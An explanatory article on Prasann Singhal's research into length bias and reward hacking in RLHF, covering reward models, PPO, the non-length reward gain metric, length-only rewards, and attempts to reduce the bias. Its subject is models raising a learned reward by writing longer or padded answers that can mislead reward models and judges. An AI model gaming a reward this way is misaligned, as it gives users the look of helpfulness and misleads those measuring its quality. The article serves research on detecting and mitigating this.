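# Prasann Singhal's research on length and reward hacking in RLHF

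## Prasann Singhal and how RLHF is trained and tested

Prasann Singhal is a natural language processing researcher and a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. As an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, he led a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model to score well on a second model that has learned from people's preferences. RLHF tends to make a model's answers longer as well as better rated. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that a large part of the better rating came from the extra length for three datasets of helpfulness judgements. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

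Singhal joined Greg Durrett's research group at UT Austin in the autumn of 2021 and majored in computer science and linguistics. His earlier papers were about reranking a model's candidate outputs efficiently and predicting, from a few examples, how a language model will perform on unfamiliar kinds of data. He writes on his homepage that he is broadly interested in how language models work and, more recently, in how the properties of data affect what different learning algorithms learn. He worked at the data company Scale AI in the summer and autumn of 2024, and the Computing Research Association gave him its Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher award for 2025, according to UT Austin Computer Science's *Record Number of Computer Science Undergraduates Earn Research Recognition* (2025). Durrett, now at New York University, lists him as a 2025 graduate who went on to a PhD at Berkeley, where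 Singhal's homepage gives his advisors as Sewon Min and Jacob Steinhardt.

Singhal wrote the length study with Durrett and two of Durrett's former doctoral students, Tanya Goyal and Jiacheng Xu. They posted the first version on 5 October 2023 and a revised one on 10 July 2024. In the revised abstract, they are more specific about the cause of the bias towards length and identify the reward models as its dominant source. The paper was an "oral spotlight" at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

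### From example answers to a reward

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches the model to predict how text continues. Developers then train it further on example answers, which makes similar answers more probable. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The examples show what an acceptable answer looks like, and RLHF adds information they lack about which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

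It begins with preference data. Each record holds a prompt and two answers to it, one preferred (y⁺) and one dispreferred (y⁻). From many such records a reward model learns to give any answer a single number, R(x, y), which should come out higher for the preferred answer than for the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

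P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater prefers the first. If the gap were 2, the probability would be 0.88, and if there were no gap, it would be 0.5. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. A reward therefore has no meaning on its own, and raw scores from two different reward models can't be compared.

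Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. In the example, if the rater preferred the first answer, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction is larger. The loss does not depend on why the rater preferred an answer, so any feature that helps sort the pairs correctly will lower it, whether that feature is accuracy or word count.

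### From a reward to a policy

The last stage changes the language model itself. The model under training, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, goes by the name of the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more probable. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this purpose, which limits the size of each update. PPO here maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

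R_final(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x))

In this formula, π is the policy and π_SFT is the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the one it started with. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the SFT model's. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

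The weight λ determines how much divergence reduces the reward. In the standard runs of *A Long Way to Go*, λ was 0.04, so a divergence of 10 reduced the reward by 0.4. A change in the policy's behaviour that caused that much divergence had to raise the reward model's score by more than 0.4 to increase the overall reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's text becomes less like them. It restrains how far the policy moves in any direction, so PPO will still make answers longer if that raises their scores and adds little divergence.

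Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces R in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where β is a scaling constant (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*). This quantity is high when the policy π gives an answer more probability than the starting model π_ref does.

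### Reward hacking and the trouble with length

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. Crude cases are easy to spot. Stiennon and colleagues, working on summarization in 2020, found that optimizing too hard against a reward model led to pathological summaries. Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that human preference for a policy's answers fell once the reward had passed a certain point. By then, ad hoc adjustments and better implementations of PPO had removed the obvious failures from many training settings. Singhal and colleagues were interested in the remaining runs that appear to work, where the reward rises and the answers read well, but nobody has established which change in the answers raised the reward.

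Length is a hard case because it is not always a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that accompanies good answers in the data without making them good. A longer answer may contain a reason or qualification that the reader needed, in which case a rater is right to prefer it, or it may just be longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that users often rate a well-formatted and eloquent answer more highly even when it is less helpful.

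Singhal and colleagues print sample answers that show both possibilities. One prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups and said nothing more. After PPO, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails and discussed each of the other options. The explanation is clumsy in places, but the longer answer is clearly better.

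Another prompt asks why adults do not roll out of bed. The SFT model answered with one sentence about muscle memory, while the policy after PPO wrote seven sentences. The longer answer started with muscle control, moved on to the danger of falling, medical conditions and medication, and ended by calling it mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which fits poorly with its opening. A rater might still prefer the longer answer because it seems more thorough, and a reward model trained on such raters' preferences would score it higher.

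The paper therefore examines how much of the optimization, and of the resulting improvement, is due to length rather than to other possible changes. It does not address whether people are wrong to like long answers.

Singhal and colleagues cite six earlier papers that had already reported longer outputs after RLHF for helpfulness, including the 2020 summarization work and WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 question-answering system. In their view, recent work on how to implement RLHF and what objective to give it had largely dismissed the increase. Dismissing it was reasonable as long as one could assume that answers grew longer because they were getting better, but few had tested that assumption by separating length from quality.

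### The models and the three datasets

The experiments used LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, with seven billion parameters. The team trained it with LoRA, which saves a lot of memory by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small set of additional ones. A PPO run took 150 to 200 steps with 64 answers in each batch, or about 32 GPU-hours. At that scale, a university group can repeat the whole procedure many times, changing one element each time.

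It is also unclear whether larger models would behave the same way. As a partial check, the team trained reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. These were only slightly more accurate at predicting preferences, which suggests that a modest increase in size would not have changed the results, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

All three datasets concern helpfulness, which the team expected to be more closely tied to length than goals such as harmlessness. They differ in task, typical answer length and, most usefully, the source of their preferences.

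| Dataset | Task | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long-form answers to open questions | Human raters | 19,600 | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions and answers | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 236 tokens |
| RLCD | Multi-turn conversation | Synthetic, from contrasting prompts | 40,000 | 45 tokens |

WebGPT is closest to the textbook description of RLHF because people compared two answers and chose one. It is also the smallest of the three datasets because such labels are expensive. In Stack, the preference is implicit. Of two answers to the same question, the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. Upvotes are plentiful and cheap to collect, but the people who cast them were not comparing a particular pair of answers.

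In RLCD, a language model writes two responses to each instruction from an Anthropic dialogue dataset, using a different prompt for each response. One prompt might ask outright for unhelpful output. The response to the better prompt is automatically labeled as preferred, so no human chooses between the answers.

A length effect found only in WebGPT could reflect the habits of one group of paid raters. If the effect also appears where the labels come from website votes or a prompting technique, those raters' habits are not enough to explain it.

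The team also started from different SFT models. For WebGPT and RLCD, they used one released with AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for research on learning from feedback. For Stack, they used one from Hugging Face's TRL library, on which they also based their training code. Before any reinforcement learning, the Stack model's answers averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 100 for WebGPT and 59 for RLCD. The final tests capped every answer at 256 tokens, so the Stack policy had much less room to lengthen its answers than the other two.

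### Judging the answers

Singhal and colleagues measured each trained policy's reward and also had simulated annotators compare models' answers, following AlpacaFarm's procedure. The reward shows whether PPO succeeded at what it was optimizing, but not whether the answers improved, since a hacked reward also rises. For the comparisons, two models answered 500 held-out prompts from each dataset. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from calls to three OpenAI models including GPT-4, then chose between the paired answers.

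The outcome is a win rate, which the paper calls a simulated preference. A rate of 50% means the panel found the two models equally good. If each of the 500 prompts counts as one independent verdict, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about four percentage points either way, so differences of one or two points mean little. The paper marks which differences pass a significance test.

Simulated judges are cheap, at around $3.50 per hundred outputs, and Dubois and colleagues had shown when they introduced AlpacaFarm that the panel's judgments agree well with people's. That agreement is some reassurance, but it would not reveal a bias that human raters shared. *ODIN* (2024), a later paper on reward hacking through response length, warns that a verbose, well-formatted but less helpful answer can often deceive language models and even human evaluators. A panel with this bias would overstate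 how much a policy had improved whenever its answers had grown longer. The reward model and the panel could then agree that PPO had helped, even if both were responding mainly to length.

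## How much of the measured gain comes from longer answers

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the mean answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack mean is at the 256-token cap on test answers (the extra token is presumably a counting difference), so the cap must have cut off almost all of those answers. Training capped WebGPT answers at 156 tokens, but the policy wrote much longer ones when the test allowed it.

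Answers also grew longer in other setups. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, a different model of the same size, and the average answer grew from 198 to 261 tokens. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers, to averages of 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

Reward and answer length both rose, and the simulated annotators preferred the trained policies to the SFT models. But the reward models already scored long answers higher than short ones, so a policy could have raised its reward simply by writing more.

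### Comparing answers of similar length

A policy can earn more reward by writing answers that score better than SFT answers of the same length, or by writing more answers of the lengths that score well. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from both models into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean rewards within each bucket. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result is the non-length reward gain (NRG):

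NRG = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (mean PPO reward in b − mean SFT reward in b)

Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, and N is the total number of answers. Dividing NRG by the overall reward gain, ΔR, gives the share of the gain that is not due to length.

Suppose each model answers 100 prompts and there are only two length buckets. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with a mean reward of 0 and 20 long ones with a mean of 1.0, for an overall mean of 0.2. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers with a mean of 0.1 and 80 long ones with a mean of 1.1, for an overall mean of 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the mean reward within each bucket rose by 0.1. Each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so NRG is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, or about 14% of the gain. The other 0.6 comes from the 60 answers that moved from the short bucket to the long one, where rewards are 1.0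 higher.

The team applied this analysis to standard PPO and to runs with three times the usual KL penalty (λ = 0.12). The 2023 version gives the full figures:

| Dataset | KL penalty | Total reward gain | NRG | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| WebGPT | High | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
| Stack | Standard | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| Stack | High | 0.67 | 0.37 | 56.5% |
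| RLCD | Standard | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| RLCD | High | 0.61 | 0.12 | 19.1% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the reward gain came from a shift towards longer answers. Moving up two length buckets, or 40 tokens, often added more reward than PPO did at a fixed length. According to the revised paper's introduction, the improvements in two settings disappear when answers of similar length are compared. That is fair for WebGPT but too strong for RLCD, where about a quarter of the gain remained.

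The 2.0% for WebGPT is also the least reliable number in the table. After standard PPO, few of the policy's answers were as short as the SFT model's, and a bucket with answers from only one model can't be used for comparison. The estimate therefore depends on the SFT model's unusually long answers and the policy's unusually short ones, which may not be typical of either. The team added the runs with a high penalty for this reason. On WebGPT, that policy averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the SFT model's 100. The share rose to 15.1%, but mainly because the total gain was much smaller. The absolute gain at fixed length was similar in both runs, at only 0.02 or 0.03.

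The totals are uncertain as well. Mean rewards listed elsewhere in the paper imply a gain of 0.39 instead of 0.20 for the high-penalty run on WebGPT, and 0.25 instead of 0.67 for the one on Stack. The percentages are therefore rough estimates.

Singhal and colleagues offer two reasons why a higher share of the gain on Stack was not due to length. First, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit in training, so PPO couldn't gain much by extending them. Without a limit, the Stack policy tended to write answers of unbounded length, and a higher cap might well have reduced the share. Second, features besides length may earn reward on technical questions. The reward improved even among answers that were already at the maximum length, which supports this explanation.

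NRG also attributes to length everything that tends to accompany it, and better data would not fix this. The policy's answer to the magnet question was longer than the SFT model's, but it was also correct, while the SFT model's was wrong. Because the policy's answer fell in a higher length bucket, NRG counts the difference in average reward between the two buckets as a length effect, whether the added words were padding or explanation. A low NRG shows that the policy gained little reward without writing more, but not that the extra writing was worthless.

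### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model altogether. In length-only PPO (LPPO), the reward for an answer y depends on its length and a target L:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens. An answer of 100 tokens, the SFT model's average, scores 1 − |0.64 − 1| = 0.64. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 212 tokens scores 0.64 again. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so 156 tokens on an unrelated subject would also score 1. Only the KL penalty, which the team kept, discourages such answers.

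The targets for the other datasets were 120 tokens for RLCD and 250 for Stack. The 2023 version lists the Stack target as 200, which would have given the policy little reason to lengthen answers that already averaged 203 tokens. The revised figure fits better with the trained policy's average of 252.

For comparison, the team ran LPPO without the KL penalty and a baseline without reinforcement learning, which sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary SFT answers, with the mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

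| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| LPPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| LPPO without KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

LPPO came within two percentage points of ordinary PPO on every dataset, a difference that could be due to chance. Both beat the SFT model by a statistically significant margin on all three datasets, while the other two methods did so only on Stack. LPPO's reward formula, which doesn't measure accuracy, relevance or clarity, therefore did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

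Length alone does not explain the wins. On WebGPT, LPPO's answers averaged 118 tokens, just 18 more than the SFT model's, and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, LPPO's answers averaged 98 tokens and won 64%, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52%. If the judges had favored answers only for their length, the longest-of-eight answers would have won more often than LPPO's. LPPO must have changed something besides length, even though its reward measured only length.

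Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. The easiest way to reach a target length is to repeat or ramble, but the penalty discourages text that the SFT model would be unlikely to write, so the policy may lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Consistent with this explanation, runs without the penalty produced longer answers than LPPO on WebGPT and RLCD, but those answers won less often. It is still a hypothesis because the team did not measure how descriptive or repetitive the answers were. The baseline may also have been weak. The longest of eight random samples could be long because it rambles, in which case selecting for length would also select for bad answers.

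On WebGPT, ordinary PPO's answers averaged 112 tokens longer than LPPO's and scored two points higher against the SFT model. Most of the extra length seems to have made little difference to the judges.

The 2023 version also compares LPPO with ordinary PPO directly, because two policies with similar win rates against the SFT model may beat it on different prompts and so differ in quality. LPPO won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The results for WebGPT and RLCD are consistent with a tie. On Stack, ordinary PPO was clearly ahead although the two policies' answers were almost equally long, so training on the learned reward model probably improved the answers in a way that the length formula could not. This agrees with the high NRG on the same dataset.

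### Whether the longer answers are better

These results are compatible with a charitable reading of RLHF, that answers grow longer because people want more information. In the 2023 version, Singhal and colleagues accept that answers of the right length are often more informative and useful, and that their experiment does not necessarily show a flaw in the preference judgments. They are more concerned that PPO had trouble raising the reward in other ways.

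In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested why a GPT-4 judge prefers longer answers. When they pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times, which added words but no information, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Human raters had similar preferences. When comparing answers with a fixed set of reference answers, they chose the detailed versions 61.6% of the time and the concise versions 10.8% of the time.

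These results make it unlikely that the judges in Singhal's experiments were just rewarding word count. They are weaker evidence against a preference for subtler padding, such as the seven sentences on why adults don't roll out of bed, each relevant but adding little. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated annotators may be biased towards length, so they rely more on their other measurements.

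The length people want also depends on the question. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five" with a question about what gives garlic its spice, which needs only a direct answer. They trained a reward model on WebGPT data balanced so that raters preferred longer answers no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy won 25% of comparisons against the ordinary PPO policy, lost 45% and tied the rest. It lost by the most on prompts where the original raters had chosen the longer answer, winning 20% and losing 56%. Where they had chosen the shorter one, the two policies were nearly level, at 30% and 34%.

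This is some evidence that length helped on the first group of prompts. But the balanced reward model was also less accurate at predicting preferences (59.1% against 62.2%), which may be why its policy lost. The policy also wrote far less than the SFT model, whose answers averaged 198 tokens, and its answers may have been too short.

A more recent experiment measured factual accuracy, which avoids the problem of biased judges. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Answers became shorter and expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.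 Pressure to be brief can therefore make answers worse, so the share of reward that comes with length doesn't measure how much text could be cut without harm.

### Other objectives and larger models

Singhal and colleagues limit their claims to helpfulness, open preference data and models of about seven billion parameters. Their one check on a different objective used a reward model trained to judge harmlessness. PPO did not lengthen answers there, perhaps because a short refusal is often the harmless response. The outputs eventually began to look strange, so this reward model also had shallow features that PPO could exploit. The length increases elsewhere therefore depend on what the reward model scores highly, and PPO does not produce them automatically.

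They also warn that larger closed models may behave differently, and that Llama 2 might avoid the problem because Meta trained it on a much more extensive set of preferences. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on size from TÜLU 2, a family of open models they tested with and without DPO. They measured win rates first against reference answers of the usual length, then against references in the same 200-word length band as the model's own answer. With the matched references, DPO's gain shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.5 to 5.1 at 13 billion, and from 8.3 to 7.0 at 70 billion. By this measure, the share of the gain that remained rose with model size, from 68% to 84%.

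That is far more than the 2% and 27% that remained on WebGPT and RLCD, but Hu and colleagues compared judges' verdicts after DPO, while NRG compares reward scores after PPO. Hu and colleagues' bands are also at least ten times as wide as the 20-token buckets, so an answer can still benefit from being longer than others in its band. The results still suggest that the WebGPT figure is a poor guide to preference training in general.

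Reward models have changed too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, consistent with the 2023 findings. Several newer models chose it more often when it was concise, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

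## Why reward models favour length and what reduces it

A policy trained with PPO benefits from writing more only if the reward model scores longer answers higher. The cause may lie in the preference data. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in more than half of the pairs in all three datasets, though not by a wide margin. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, reports a similar tilt in its training data, where the longer answer is preferred in around 60% of pairs.

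The trained reward models' scores followed length far more closely than that. To measure this, the team calculated the Pearson correlation between length and reward across eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged the results over many prompts. A value of 1 means reward rises linearly with length, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Dataset | Preferred answer is longer | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
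|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. On WebGPT, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 18,000 pairs was less than six percentage points more accurate than a rule that uses only length. WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance but the highest correlation between length and reward, so the size of the imbalance can't fully explain the correlation.

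A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even when length only weakly predicts preferences. Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two WebGPT answers was longer. It would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one 0.23 higher, because in the Bradley-Terry formula that gap corresponds to a 55.7% probability that the longer answer is preferred. It would be wrong about 44% of the pairs, yet its scores would depend entirely on length. The correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how well length predicts preferences, so a high value may only mean that the model learned little else.

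The ideal correlation between reward and length is not necessarily zero. Hu and colleagues found that longer answers are preferred largely because they contain more information, so a reward model that detected information would also tend to score longer answers higher.

### What the reward models learned during training

To find out which pairs shaped the reward models, the team adapted a method from *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020). It involves training a classifier for several epochs (passes through the data) and recording, after each one, the probability the classifier gives each example's label in the dataset. Examples with a consistently high probability are easy to learn, those whose probability fluctuates are ambiguous, and those with a consistently low probability are hard, often because the label is wrong.

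A reward model produces scores instead of label probabilities, so Singhal and colleagues used the score gap between the two answers. For pair i, the average gap over E epochs is:

c̄ᵢ = [1 / (E − 1)] · Σₑ₌₂ᴱ [Rₑ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − Rₑ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

They trained for five epochs and left out the first, which was noisy. A large positive value means the model strongly favoured the answer recorded as preferred, and a large negative value means it strongly favoured the other. A value near zero means it barely distinguished between the two.

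For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero throughout training. By contrast, the vast majority of examples were easy in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped. Singhal's team then grouped the preference pairs by average gap and found that the share in which the preferred answer was longer rose steadily with the gap. The preferred answer was usually longer when the model was confidently right and shorter when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model usually favoured the longer answer.

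The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where Bu and colleagues later found a similar asymmetry with a different base model. Their ordinary reward model was wrong on 64% of the pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer, but on only 19% of the pairs where they preferred the longer one.

Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is also the preferred one, may dominate what a reward model learns, so that it makes little progress on pairs with subtler differences. This is plausible, but the grouping doesn't establish it, because the easy pairs could be a result of the length bias rather than its cause. The gaps come from the trained model's own scores. If those scores depend mostly on length for any reason, pairs with a large difference in length will have large gaps, positive or negative according to the label, and the graph would look the same.

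The Bradley-Terry loss also gives reason to doubt that easy pairs dominate. It weights each pair's influence on an update by one minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded preference. This weight is about 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, but only 0.12 for an easy pair once its reward gap has reached 2.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze a simplified version of DPO with the same weighting. They show that the first update moves the model towards any feature that is more common, on average, in preferred answers. A slight tendency for preferred answers to be longer across the whole dataset would be enough to teach a preference for length. The two accounts may overlap, since pairs with a large difference in length also have more influence on how the model treats length.

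### Changing PPO

The team also tried to stop PPO from exploiting length while keeping the same reward model. The simplest change was to triple the KL weight λ to 0.12, which they expected to keep answer lengths closer to the SFT model's. Larger values prevented training from converging.

The team also omitted long outputs. They set a base length near the SFT model's average: 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. If an answer exceeded this by more than 24 tokens, they replaced it with another random answer from the batch so that PPO never reinforced the long one.

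They also tried subtracting reward for length directly:

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ

N is the base length and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. If N is 100 tokens, the reward falls by 0.5σ for a 150-token answer and rises by 0.5σ for a 50-token answer.

Reward scaling, which earlier work recommended for stabilizing PPO, replaces the reward R with (R − μ)/σ, where μ is a moving average of the reward. Subtracting μ shifts every answer's reward equally, but dividing by σ changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL weight λ by that constant. Scaling therefore acts like raising λ when σ is above 1 and lowering it when σ is below 1.

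The table gives the results of each change. Rewards are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Method | Mean tokens | Mean reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | SFT model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| WebGPT | Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Higher λ | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| WebGPT | Omit long outputs | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |
| WebGPT | Length penalty | Failed | – | – |
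| WebGPT | Reward scaling | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Stack | SFT model | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| Stack | Standard PPO | 257 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Stack | Higher λ | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Stack | Omit long outputs | Failed | – | – |
| Stack | Length penalty | Failed | – | – |
| Stack | Reward scaling | 249 | 0.40 | 46% |
| RLCD | SFT model | 59 | 4.40 | 37% |
| RLCD | Standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |
| RLCD | Higher λ | 97 | 5.20 | 43% |
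| RLCD | Omit long outputs | Failed | – | – |
| RLCD | Length penalty | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |
| RLCD | Reward scaling | 82 | 5.00 | 41% |

Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the SFT model and earned less reward than standard PPO. The best results were on WebGPT, where reward scaling kept 57% of the reward gain with only 22% of the increase in length, and the judges found its answers about as good as those from standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, every policy that trained successfully lost to standard PPO by a statistically significant margin.

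The lower reward is not surprising, since any restriction on PPO is likely to reduce the score it can reach. The team's comparison of rewards at similar lengths is more informative. On WebGPT and RLCD, the pattern was much the same as before. The changes made PPO optimize less, but did not get it to improve other features instead.

In the four failed runs, the reward did not increase during training. Singhal and colleagues take this as further evidence of how much PPO relies on length. They tried several forms of the penalty and saw similar failures, so the cause was not one badly chosen formula. The omission runs are harder to interpret. On Stack, the cutoff was 224 tokens and the SFT model's answers already averaged 203, so the rule probably discarded a large part of every batch. Training could have stalled for lack of usable answers.

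### Changing the preference data

The remaining changes affect what the reward model learns. Length balancing removes pairs of answers until longer and shorter answers are preferred equally often. The team grouped the pairs into 10-token bins by difference in length. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300.

Random-pair augmentation adds pairs amounting to 25% of the original data. Each pair labels the dispreferred answer to one prompt as better than the preferred answer to a different prompt. This trains the reward model to score a poor answer to the right question above a good answer to the wrong one. The method does not target length, but it probably discourages it a little, because the answer labeled as worse was preferred in its original pair and is therefore more likely to be long.

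Confidence-based truncation uses the score gaps from the training analysis. The team trained a new reward model on the roughly 50% of pairs with gaps nearest zero, leaving out pairs the original model was confident about. The paper's inequalities for this cutoff contradict its written description, so it is a little uncertain exactly which pairs the team kept.

| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
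|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | Not run | Not run |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
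| RLCD | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked well on Stack. The balanced policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the SFT model's, and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. The comparison may have favoured the balanced policy, because the 256-token cap cut off almost all of standard PPO's answers but left the balanced policy room to finish. But the augmented policy's answers also ran up to the cap and still beat standard PPO's 58% of the time, so a better reward model can improve Stack answers without that advantage.

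On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance, and the team did not run PPO with it. They conclude that the model had little besides length to learn. Bu and colleagues used the same method and reduced the correlation from 0.51 to −0.11, while accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The near-chance result therefore does not follow from the dataset alone. Bu and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned on conversations, which may have made features other than length easier to learn.

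RLCD is the puzzling case, because a correlation of 0.62 survived even though length no longer predicted the label. The theory of Moya and colleagues helps to show what balancing can and can't do. With one feature for real quality and one for length, their solution gives length a weight proportional to:

v · μ_length − k · μ_quality

Each μ is the average amount by which preferred answers exceed dispreferred ones in that feature, v is the average squared difference in quality, and k is the average product of the differences in quality and length. Balancing sets μ_length to zero, but the second term remains. If preferred answers have a bigger advantage in quality when they are longer, k is positive and the weight on length is negative. This negative weight offsets the length that comes with quality. In this simplified setting it does so exactly, so score gaps on balanced pairs don't correlate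 with length.

The results for WebGPT and Stack are close to this prediction, but the RLCD result is not. One possible reason is that the team measured the correlation on sets of sampled answers, not on the balanced training pairs. If the reward model had learned to reward detail, and the longer samples contained more of it, the correlation would persist for a reason that balancing was not meant to remove. Singhal and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that the length bias is hard to eliminate. Testing the two explanations would require answers that differ in length but not in content.

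Truncation most directly tests their idea about easy pairs. If training on those pairs had caused the model's preference for length, removing them should have weakened it considerably. On WebGPT, the correlation with length hardly changed. It fell further on Stack, but accuracy dropped to 59.5%, no better than always choosing the longer answer.

Two more experiments on RLCD are also inconclusive. When the team removed the middle of the distribution and trained only on the confident pairs, the pattern of gaps kept its shape, so those pairs may be enough for the model to learn the preference for length. When they removed only the easiest pairs, the remaining gaps clustered around zero, much as they did on WebGPT. The model had apparently been learning other useful features from the easy pairs too.

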